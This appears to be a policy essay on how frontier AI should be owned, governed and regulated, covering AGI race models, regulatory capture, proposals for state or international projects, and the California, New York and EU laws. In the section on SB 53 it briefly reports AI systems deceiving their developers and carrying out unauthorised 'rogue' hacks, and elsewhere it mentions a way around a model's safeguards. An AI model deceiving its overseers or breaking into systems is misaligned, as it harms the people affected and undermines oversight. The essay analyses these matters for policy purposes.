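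In the same model, private supply works better for weapons, because a government can test a weapon against written requirements and innovation matters a great deal. Public provision works better for foreign policy and the armed forces, where needs change unpredictably and a private owner could demand a huge payment in an emergency. Military AI has features of both. The armed forces can test a model before they buy it, but they will keep finding uses that nobody anticipated when they signed the contract, and each one may reopen the negotiation. Thayer's complaint about a supplier's "private veto" is a version of this problem.

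Non-voting shares in an AI company would not count as ownership in this model, because their holders have no right to decide what the contract leaves open. The model does cover regulation, because Hart and colleagues treat any regulatory policy as an incomplete contract. Like a contractor, a developer that must pass certain tests has reason to economise on whatever the tests don't cover.

### How fast to adopt AI

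*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. Each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster, such as mass disinformation or AI-aided cyberattacks. If it does, the damage is greater the more capable the technology is, and some sectors cannot switch back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

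A planner acting for society would switch a sector to a new technology once the extra output outweighed the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. That loss depends on the chance that a disaster strikes now, the chance that the sector can't switch back, and the lifetime cost if it can't. A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the damage it would suffer itself, so it switches too early. Firms may also adopt the technology in the wrong order. Disinformation may be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company, which would then be among the first to adopt.

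Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model by assuming a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous and that, if it is, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average. They also assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. Then 20 years without a disaster would lower that chance only to about 8%. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

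In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly when the potential damage is large, because a more capable technology does more damage if things go wrong, and a short delay sacrifices little when growth will be high for a long time afterwards. In sectors where the potential damage is small, faster growth speeds up adoption. The direction of the result is more informative than the 60-year figure, which is fragile because the model discounts the future at 4% a year. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8% a year is worth 500 times its first-year size, compared with about 71 times if it grows by 2.6%.

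A regulator could correct the firms' choices by taxing each sector an amount equal to the expected damage that its firms ignore. A single tax for all sectors would slow adoption but couldn't change the order in which sectors adopt. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which lets low-risk sectors choose freely and bars high-risk sectors from adopting until a set date. They see a similar approach in the European Union's AI Act, which puts stricter rules on high-risk uses.

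The argument for delay depends heavily on how society learns about harm. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that time alone reveals the danger, however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that harm shows up only through use, which can reverse the advice to delay. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if used, with a 30% chance that it also causes damage of 4 in each period, and ignore discounting. Full adoption in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. But society then knows whether AI is harmful and can stop if it is, so the second period is worth 0.7 on average. Full adoption is therefore worth 0.5 overall, compared with 0 for never adopting.

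If society can't stop, full adoption in the same example loses 0.2 each period. Gans finds that a limited trial can still be worthwhile when adoption is irreversible, if the chance of harm is low enough. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that learning through use could justify experiments in a few sectors.

Some effects of AI can be learned from tests before release, while others are learned through use. OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to find weaknesses in cryptography, but a laboratory test could hardly show what years of chatbot use do to schoolchildren. Reversibility also varies. A hospital can stop using a diagnostic tool, but nobody can recall leaked model weights. So the economic models support adopting AI at different speeds, with early trials where harm is visible and use is easy to stop, and testing before release otherwise.

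In separate work, Gans finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, work better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability is a weak deterrent if the damage is too large for any company to pay for.

### Competition and the race to AGI

In Hart and colleagues' model, competition makes a contractor take quality into account when customers can judge it and change supplier, because he loses money if it falls. This works poorly for many public uses of AI. If an algorithm rejects someone's benefit claim, for example, they can't take the claim to a rival agency. The agency could switch suppliers on the claimant's behalf, but only if it notices that quality is poor.

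Competition can also affect safety investment differently along the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides a language model and several rivals that build products on it. Competition generally leads the product makers to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The model provider may invest too little, because part of the benefit of its safety work goes to others.

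Competition among frontier developers may be dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide their resources between speed, which improves their chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which makes catastrophe less likely. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, explains that a rival's catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

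In this model, giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes catastrophe more likely depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. When there are few firms, extra resources may make development safer, so a cap on computing power could increase the risk of catastrophe.

Firms might also slow down without government intervention. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can each pause or race at any time.

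In one possible outcome, the leader races to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then waits for either the research or the rival firm to catch up. Faster safety research and more patient firms make this outcome easier to sustain. But both firms racing at full speed can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI, so firms may not slow down even when they could.

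Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some settings. UChicago Harris adds that such a project could encourage private rivals to be more careful too. This result depends on the government staying cautious, but states may themselves be racing each other. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan observes that the United States and China are accelerating investment while acknowledging the risk of global catastrophe, and models them as rivals who each fear coming second. A public project that entered the race to beat another country would add another competitor.

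Governments may also want to own AI companies for the money. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models how much of the gains from AI reach the public through taxes, public ownership and other claims. In the model, raising the public share from a low level to about a third matters more than moving from there to full nationalisation. If that is right, taxes and smaller stakes could bring in much of the money, so the case for full state ownership has to rest mainly on control over decisions.

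### Harm that is hard to see

Hart and colleagues assume that the government can observe quality even when it can't prove a problem in court, and Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone recognises a disaster when it happens. Harm from AI is often less obvious than these models assume. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread over many people, appears late or is hard to trace to its source. A screening tool that wrongly rejects a few qualified applicants at each of a thousand employers might do a lot of damage without anyone noticing a pattern.

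Poor information weakens each of the three roles. A buyer can't switch away from a bad system if it doesn't know the system is bad, and a regulator can't set Acemoglu and Lensman's taxes without estimating the damage in each sector. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes regulators who may have to judge a system only by its outputs, because trade secrets protect its weights and training data. Providers then have considerable room to evade the rules, especially where the regulator has to prove a violation. Ownership could give officials better access, though it would make them somewhat less independent.

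### Governments with interests of their own

Hart and colleagues relax the assumption of a benevolent government in two ways. A corrupt politician prefers to privatise, because a company will pay a bigger bribe for a profitable contract than a manager will pay for a public job he could soon lose. A politician who rewards supporters with public jobs has the opposite bias and keeps too much in-house. Which bias is worse for AI depends on the country, but AI companies have a lot of money and employ few people, so corruption seems the more likely problem.

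Regulators can serve private interests without taking bribes. In 1971 George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, such as rules that keep out new competitors. A few companies with much at stake organise more easily than millions of people who each lose a little. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole later modelled this regulatory capture as a problem of information. A legislature relies on an agency to find out what a firm knows, and the firm gains if the agency keeps quiet. The legislature can respond by rewarding honest reports or by choosing rules under which the firm gains less from secrecy.

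*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture because it changes quickly, its resources are concentrated and companies know far more than regulators. It warns that companies promote standards that mirror their own practices and that rivals with fewer resources struggle to meet.

An AI company that asks for regulation may therefore be trying to hold back competitors. Bueno de Mesquita suggests it may instead want common rules because they would let every firm spend more on safety without falling behind. A company could have both motives. A proposal that would force the company to change its behaviour is better evidence of the safety motive than one that turns its existing practice into law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also doubts that Stigler's account fits, since technology companies have seldom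 lobbied for regulation that would shut out competitors.

The most direct evidence on capture in AI policy comes from *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). They define capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence and goes against the public interest. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including one current and one former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI.

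Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US AI policy, though many worried about its influence. The channels they discussed most often were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing information, such as withholding it | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
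| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of them feared weak regulation or none at all, rather than the excessive regulation described in Stigler's theory. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and one of those three thought barriers to entry were irrelevant when a single training run costs billions of dollars.

These counts show what a small group of experts considered important, not how often each channel changes policy. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly for convenience and showed them a list of channels, which may have influenced their answers. The interviews also predate the US government's informal control over model releases in 2026, which gave companies new reasons to seek influence and gave officials new favours to grant.

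Birhane, Angius and colleagues are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They examined 100 news articles published around four AI policy events between 2023 and 2025 and found 249 cases that fit patterns of capture. The most common were narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" and attempts to get around existing law. This is useful evidence of what companies do, but many of these cases might not meet Wei and colleagues' definition, because a company can repeat a slogan without changing any policy.

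Public comments, one formal channel for influencing regulators, look less lopsided. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry control what regulators know. It left out more than 10,000 very short submissions, about four-fifths of them from individuals, so it provides little evidence about how ordinary citizens fare. It also doesn't cover private meetings, where some of the influence that worried Wei's interviewees takes place.

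Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, along with funding for AI research that doesn't depend on industry. This fits Laffont and Tirole's diagnosis, because an agency that can test a model itself can rely less on what the developer chooses to tell it. The same expertise would help a government write better contracts or supervise a company it partly owned.

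## Plans for joint or state-run AI development and the precedents they use

A government that doesn't want to depend on what AI companies tell it could develop AI itself, or jointly with companies and other governments. People who propose this often cite atomic energy and satellite communications in the United States as precedents. Congress worked out who should oversee atomic energy after the army had built the bomb in secret, but it settled who would own and direct the satellite communications company before the company had launched anything.

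### Atomic energy

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, belonged to the US government, and an army general ran it. Companies and universities did much of the work under contract. DuPont built and operated the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, and the University of California managed the laboratory at Los Alamos.

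The Manhattan Project's contractors answered to the army, which answered to hardly anyone. Only a few congressional leaders knew the project existed, according to Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, and Vice President Harry Truman found out only after President Roosevelt died. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that much of the money sat in a secret trust account, so most members of Congress couldn't use their power over spending to ask questions.

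Scientists on the Manhattan Project also had little say in decisions about the bomb. In 1945 a civilian-led Interim Committee advised the president on nuclear energy and on using the bomb against Japan. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the four physicists who advised the committee were not full members and that their recommendations were not binding. Many of their colleagues disagreed with them about using the bomb and objected in a report and a petition, but neither changed the decision.

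The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the atomic programme from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The commission owned the country's fissionable material and the plants that produced it. Information about atomic weapons and materials stayed secret unless the commission chose to release it. Congress also set up a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each house, and required the commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". This improved oversight, because the committee could question officials and change the law. But its members shared secrets that other legislators couldn't see, and voters had little information with which to judge either the committee or the commission. The committee also often pressed the commission to build more and faster.

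Secrecy also contributed to the United States breaking a promise to Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in writing that full cooperation on atomic energy would continue after the war until both countries decided to end it. Most of the legislators who voted for the 1946 Act had never heard of the agreements, and the Act cut Britain off. Britain then spent heavily to develop the bomb by itself.

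In 1954 Congress let private companies own reactors and made the Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting the new industry and keeping it safe. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 ended this dual role. It abolished the commission, gave reactor safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and moved research and weapons production to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The weapons plants therefore stayed under the agency that promoted nuclear technology. Congress created an outside safety board for them in the defence authorisation act for 1989, but the department must only respond to the board's recommendations and can reject them.

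People harmed by the programme struggled to hold anyone accountable. In 1984 a federal judge held the government liable for some cancers among people who had lived downwind of the Nevada test site. An appeals court reversed the ruling in 1987 because federal law protects officials' policy decisions from such claims. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990, almost 40 years after the Nevada tests began.

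### Comsat and Intelsat

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created Comsat, a private company with a public purpose. When it sold shares in 1964, half went to communications companies such as AT&T and half to the general public. Each group elected six directors, and the president appointed three more with the Senate's consent. The Act gave the president's directors no veto and didn't specify whom they should represent. The other 12 could outvote them, so the government influenced Comsat mainly through the regulator and the State Department.

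Comsat represented the United States in Intelsat, an international consortium founded in 1964 to build a global satellite network. Members' voting power depended mostly on how much they invested in and used the system, but one chamber gave each country one vote, and some decisions needed a supermajority. Bostrom notes that the United States dominated Intelsat at first and other members gained power gradually. Members earned a return on their investment. The Soviet Union set up a rival system, and several countries launched their own satellites, so shared ownership did not produce a monopoly. Intelsat eventually became a private company.

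Intelsat's members could hold one another to account as investors, but ordinary citizens could influence its board only through their national government and, usually, a telephone authority. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) nevertheless presents Intelsat as an overlooked model for AI, because people will probably use AGI mainly for commerce rather than for war or pure science.

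### Control without a takeover

Cheng and Katzke's essay *Soft Nationalization* forecasts what the US government will do rather than recommending a policy. They expect officials to respond to each new security worry by tightening control a little, and list 13 sets of measures officials could use. To gain influence over a company's management, for example, officials could start with advisers, then demand a joint management committee, then seats on the board, and finally the power to approve senior executives. In one scenario, set in 2029, the United States learns that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous weapons. It responds by placing directors on AI companies' boards, requiring security clearances for key researchers and issuing permits for advanced chips, but shareholders still own the companies.

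One reader objected that "soft nationalization" is a poor name for measures such as government contracts and routine oversight, which are common in industries that nobody considers nationalised. The reply conceded that the term doesn't suit many of these measures individually. It fits better when officials combine several and the company can no longer make major decisions alone.

The Cairo Review argues that the move toward state control of AI has already begun and describes how it might proceed. Officials would first gain information through reports and tests, then require their permission for some training and releases. Next, they would bring companies into classified work and claim priority access to hardware. They would seriously consider a formal takeover only if all this failed or a crisis struck.

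The account draws on the government's temporary restriction of Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Amazon's cloud business reportedly warned officials about a way around the model's safeguards, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House then seem to have improvised a decision together. For the public, this brings back the problem of many hands and leaves it unclear who is owed an explanation of the decision. Cheng and Katzke ask what checks should protect society from such a concentration of power, but leave the question for later research.

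### Selling shares to the world

Bostrom's plan, open global investment, would keep AI development in private companies and encourage people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. It could involve one company or several, and Bostrom doesn't say which is better. In the single-company version, the US government would help one American firm get ahead, perhaps by restricting its competitors' access to chips and letting the firm buy those competitors. Even rival states could invest, with each country limited to perhaps 20% of the shares.

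The host government could still block a dangerous product or halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. To make the promise credible, the company could put some of its data centres abroad. Bostrom also suggests giving several countries cryptographic keys, so that the data centres would run only while enough of those countries kept sending approval. It would take two-thirds of the countries to shut the data centres down.

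Owning shares would not necessarily bring much control. In Bostrom's example, ordinary shares carry one vote each, and special shares, some of which might go to founders, carry 1,000. If founders held a million special shares and everyone else held a billion ordinary ones, each side would have a billion votes, but the founders would be entitled to only about 0.1% of the profits.

Bostrom argues that this would still be fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. A project owned equally by all Americans would score about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of humanity would have nothing.

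The comparison works better for money than for control. The richest 1% of people own almost half of the world's wealth, and if they held AI shares in the same proportion, they would need few allies to win any vote. An American with no savings would have no vote in the company but an equal vote for the government that ran a national project. A foreigner with no savings would get little from either arrangement unless a government or charity bought shares for them.

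Bostrom also trusts property law more than treaties. Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, whereas the US Constitution requires due process and fair compensation when the government takes property, including foreigners' property. This gives investors good reason to expect their money back but less reason to expect to keep their influence, since a government that pays compensation can still take the company.

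Bostrom compares his plan with three others:

| Alternative | Why Bostrom prefers open investment | What the alternative does better |
|---|---|---|
| A Manhattan Project for AGI | Needs little public money, lets foreigners take part and leaves more than one centre of power | He lists no advantages |
| A CERN for AGI, after the European physics laboratory | Quicker to set up, easier to fund and less exposed to spies among an international staff | Potentially fairer between countries than a national project, and more acceptable to great powers |
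| An Intelsat for AGI | Private investors can join and would have a reason to resist a seizure | May seem more legitimate, and could give other countries a better deal on tax |

### A partnership with allies

The US-led partnership in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* would grow in five phases:

1. The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands agree on a pilot project with private companies. They order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
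2. They build a highly secure computing cluster, probably in the United States, and train one frontier model. Users in member countries reach it through a central service or through licensed organisations that hold copies.
3. If the pilot goes well, they repeat it with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years.
4. Chip makers sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps only to the partnership, which draws the remaining projects in.
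5. The partnership shares some evidence about its work with rivals such as China, to show them that it isn't hiding a training run.

Governments and companies would pay for the project together, but the US government would probably make the decisions after consulting the other participants, who could complain or leave. The paper also considers requiring unanimous decisions, giving each country one vote, and allocating votes in proportion to funding. It expects the United States to reject all three, since they could produce deadlock or leave it outvoted.

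The threat to leave has some force at the start, because the partnership would need Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms to make its chips. The threat would probably weaken with time, since by the fourth phase a country that left might lose access to the best models and chips. Allies in East Asia also rely on American military protection. Britain's experience in 1946 suggests that allies should settle their rights before the project succeeds, preferably in a law that Congress has seen.

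Citizens would influence the partnership through their own governments. The paper expects the high cost to provoke public debate in several countries and calls for strong oversight by Congress and the courts. It ranks an international project above a private or national one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. It ranks the international project below a national one for security, and last for feasibility. These rankings are the paper's judgements, and some depend on allies having more influence than the plan gives them.

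### Safeguards inside a state project

Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't argue for or against a centralised US project. She asks how to make one safer if the government creates it. Congress would establish a civilian-led board of technical experts with binding authority, which neither the Interim Committee nor the weapons plants' safety board ever had. Staff would have to present a safety case, meaning a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, at these points:

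- before training starts;
- after the first stage of training, called pre-training;
- before anyone inside the project uses the model;
- before the model gains access to more systems, data or computing power.

A supermajority of the board would have to approve each step, but any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the president could order a halt at any time.

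Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing the board in a similar way to existing nuclear safety bodies, which have up to five members and, in the case of the weapons safety board, no more than three from one party. If the president's party held three of five seats, it could approve a model alone by simple majority, but not if approval required four votes. Either rule would offer little protection if the president could dismiss members for how they voted.

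The board would judge only whether a model was technically safe to train and use inside the project. No checkpoint covers public release, and other officials would decide how to use the technology strategically. A model could therefore pass every safety test and still help a government spy on its opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse considers the concentration of power a serious problem but leaves it out of her proposal.

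Citizens would rely mainly on Congress and internal critics. A special inspector general could audit the project, and staff could challenge a decision through a representative who kept their names secret. The Defense Department's inspector general already sends Congress regular reports, which must become public within 60 days, except for any material that could harm national security. Because the project would be so secret, that exception might cover most of what the public wanted to know.

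The four plans compare as follows:

| | Soft nationalisation | Open global investment | Allied partnership | Centralised US project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | Mainly private shareholders | Shareholders around the world | Governments and companies, jointly | The US government controls it, perhaps through contractors |
| Who decides on release? | The company, subject to growing official control | The company, within the host government's rules | Mainly the US government | The executive branch, once the board has approved training and internal use |
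| Who can veto? | Officials, where they have acquired that power | The company and the host government, and perhaps groups of other countries | The US government; allies can only withdraw | A minority of the board, or the president |
| What can citizens do? | Vote and sue | Vote, boycott and buy shares | Vote and debate in each member country | Vote, and read whatever Congress and auditors publish |

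### One project or several

A single Western project would remove some of the pressure to rush, because its developers would have no Western competitors. This fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model of the race to AGI. A single project might also be harder to steal from, since there would be fewer systems to protect and the government could supply its best security.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds it uncertain whether a single project would reduce racing or improve security. Regulation could slow a race between separate companies, which also compete to appear safe. Pooling the West's chips might give it a bigger lead over China and therefore more time for caution. But China might pool its own chips in response, and it would be hard to pause a project that politicians had justified as a way to beat China. A single project's models would be harder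 to steal, but China would also have more reason to try to steal them.

The effect of centralising AI development on who holds power is easier to predict. With one project, fewer outside experts would be able to spot wrongdoing, and nobody would be competing to sell the most advanced systems to the public. The president would also find it easier to work closely with one project than with five. Forethought therefore thinks centralising is "probably net bad", partly because it would make a coup easier, though it stresses that it is very unsure. The project's founders could limit its authority and require it to share its models, but a government could later abandon those rules. Companies have a more dependable reason to keep selling their best models, because they lose money if they stop.

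Secrecy makes the concentration worse. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* attributes some Cold War panics, including American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, to secrecy that left few people able to check the facts. The people running a secret AI project might likewise wrongly believe that a rival was about to overtake them, and cut their safety work in response.

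Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* makes a case for a monopoly. It argues that most of the benefit of an international project would come from making it the only developer of AGI while making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. This is compatible with the earlier paper's worries, provided that other countries hold real power over the project. The allied partnership would eventually come close to a monopoly but leave the final say with Washington, so it would do much more to create a single developer than to guard against dictatorship in the leading country. Forethought did most of its work on international projects in a line of research it no longer plans to pursue, according to its *The International AGI Project Series* (2026).

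Bostrom's answer to concentrated power is a double veto. If a private company develops AGI under government regulation, either the company or the government can stop a system from being built or released. A state project has only one such decision-maker. The second veto helps when one side wants to do something reckless or illegal and the other doesn't.

Giving both the company and the state a veto doesn't help if both want to go ahead, which is likely when a release promises profits for the company and a military advantage for the state. The two vetoes may also stop being independent. Bostrom expects that very fast progress could require officials to work unusually closely with the company, perhaps from inside it, which would make it even harder for the company to refuse them. The public has neither veto, but it has a better chance of hearing about a disagreement between two independent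 organisations than about one inside a ministry.

The case for keeping several AI projects seems stronger than the case for merging them, as long as companies can still be regulated and the benefits of a merger depend on how China reacts. It would weaken if strong evidence emerged that competition was about to cause a catastrophe that regulation couldn't prevent. Even then, it would be safer for other governments and an independent board to have binding vetoes before the merger than to ask for them later.

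### Where the analogies fail

The Manhattan Project had no private shareholders to buy out. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that nationalising the leading AI companies at market prices would cost trillions of dollars, and predicts strong legal and political opposition to seizing them for less. Comsat raised private money, but Congress wrote its rules before anyone bought a share. A government that wanted similar rules for today's AI companies would have to bargain with the existing owners or overrule them.

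The atomic bomb was not a commercial product. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, rejects the comparison between his chips and atomic bombs, and The Cairo Review notes his point that the chips also serve video games, logistics and medical imaging. Huang has an interest in selling chips freely, but he is right that weapons-style controls would restrict many harmless uses. Intelsat is a better match because it sold a service. But its satellites only carried messages, whereas an AI model can write them, advise the people who receive them or decide a benefit claim.

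More than a billion people now use AI, so a government could hardly make the whole industry secret without anyone noticing. It could, however, keep the newest models to itself and leave older ones on sale, so that the public saw a busy market but knew little about the most important systems. Users might also vote against a government that took away a product they relied on, a democratic pressure that the Manhattan Project never faced.

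Perhaps the biggest difference between AI models and nuclear material is that models can be copied. The allied plan compares sending a trained model to licensed organisations with sending enriched uranium to power stations. Inspectors can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but someone who copies a model leaves the original untouched and can copy it again. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, and other spies passed its secrets to the Soviet Union, which still had to build enormous plants to use them. A thief with a finished AI model would need only enough chips to run it.

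The nuclear comparison works better for chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make. The same paper notes that for many steps in chip production, only one to three companies can do the work, while each item on the international nuclear control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Controlling chips could therefore effectively limit who trains the largest models, but it would do less to stop people from using a stolen model.

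### What a few precedents can prove

A precedent can show that something is possible. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* fairly calls Intelsat a "proof of concept" for a multilateral project in a commercially and strategically important technology. Similarly, the 1946 Act shows that the United States might cut off a close partner, and the Atomic Energy Commission shows that an agency can promote and regulate the same industry for 20 years before Congress separates the two jobs.

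These cases don't show how likely such outcomes are, because they aren't a random sample of the joint and state-run projects that governments have tried, and projects that collapsed early tend not to become models. People also tend to choose precedents that fit their conclusions. Someone who cares most about speed will think of the Manhattan Project, while someone who cares about fairness between countries will prefer CERN or Intelsat.

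Two or three cases cannot show which feature of a project produced its result. Atomic energy and satellites differed in ownership, but also in military importance, cost and whether the country was at war when the work began. Comsat shows that a president can appoint directors to a private company's board, but finding out whether such directors protect the public would require identifying decisions that would have gone differently without them.

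## How regulation works in law and in practice

Joint AI projects are still proposals, but governments already regulate frontier developers. California, New York and the European Union have done so through published laws. The US federal government has relied on an executive order, export controls and requests to companies, under a framework it has not published.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

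A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe which capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it manages models it uses only internally. With each new model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

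California's SB 53 sets no acceptable level of risk. Each large developer writes its own framework and must then follow it, so the state's attorney general can sue a company for breaking commitments that used to be voluntary. But a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. It may also weaken its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

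In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence before anyone knows which rules would work. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and then checks their claims. That makes sense for a technology that changes every few months, but only if the state can check. Singer and colleagues accept that California must get better at evaluating models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

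SB 53 requires developers to report only a narrow set of incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report harm from such a risk within 15 days. They must also report a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. They must report stolen weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. An AI system could therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it. Pho (2026) found in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called that a mistake.

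Citizens will learn little from the incident reports that companies file, because the reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Employees could supply some of the missing information, but the Act's new whistleblower protections apply only to staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments. Other employees keep their existing protection under California law for reporting violations.

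SB 53 also excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. A federal agency that buys AI could therefore use its contract terms to override part of a state safety law.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies much of California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it, and signed the amendment in March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

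The amended text from the New York State Senate is still tougher than SB 53 in several ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, rather than 15 days. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, and it charges large developers for its running costs, so it depends less on the legislature for money. No large developer may build or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners. This requirement resembles a licence, but the Act doesn't let the office reject a statement because the model is dangerous.

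The state has begun to prepare for enforcement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit and the new office opened registration. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second bill that would go further by requiring independent audits by state-licensed auditors, and might limit the computing power companies use.

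Neither state gives citizens a right to sue over a violation. Both laws reserve their main penalties for large developers, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties. Illinois has passed a similar law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states' laws and argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

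### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open models have exemptions.

Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test and secure them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

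The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a provider to restrict or withdraw it. Neither American state law gives officials a comparable power over a model's release. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change the fine. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, 3% would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

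The EU has phased in these powers slowly. The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. In November 2025 it proposed postponing the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, until as late as December 2027 for most of those uses. The proposal did not postpone the main duties of general-purpose model providers.

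| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the most duties? | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The same | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
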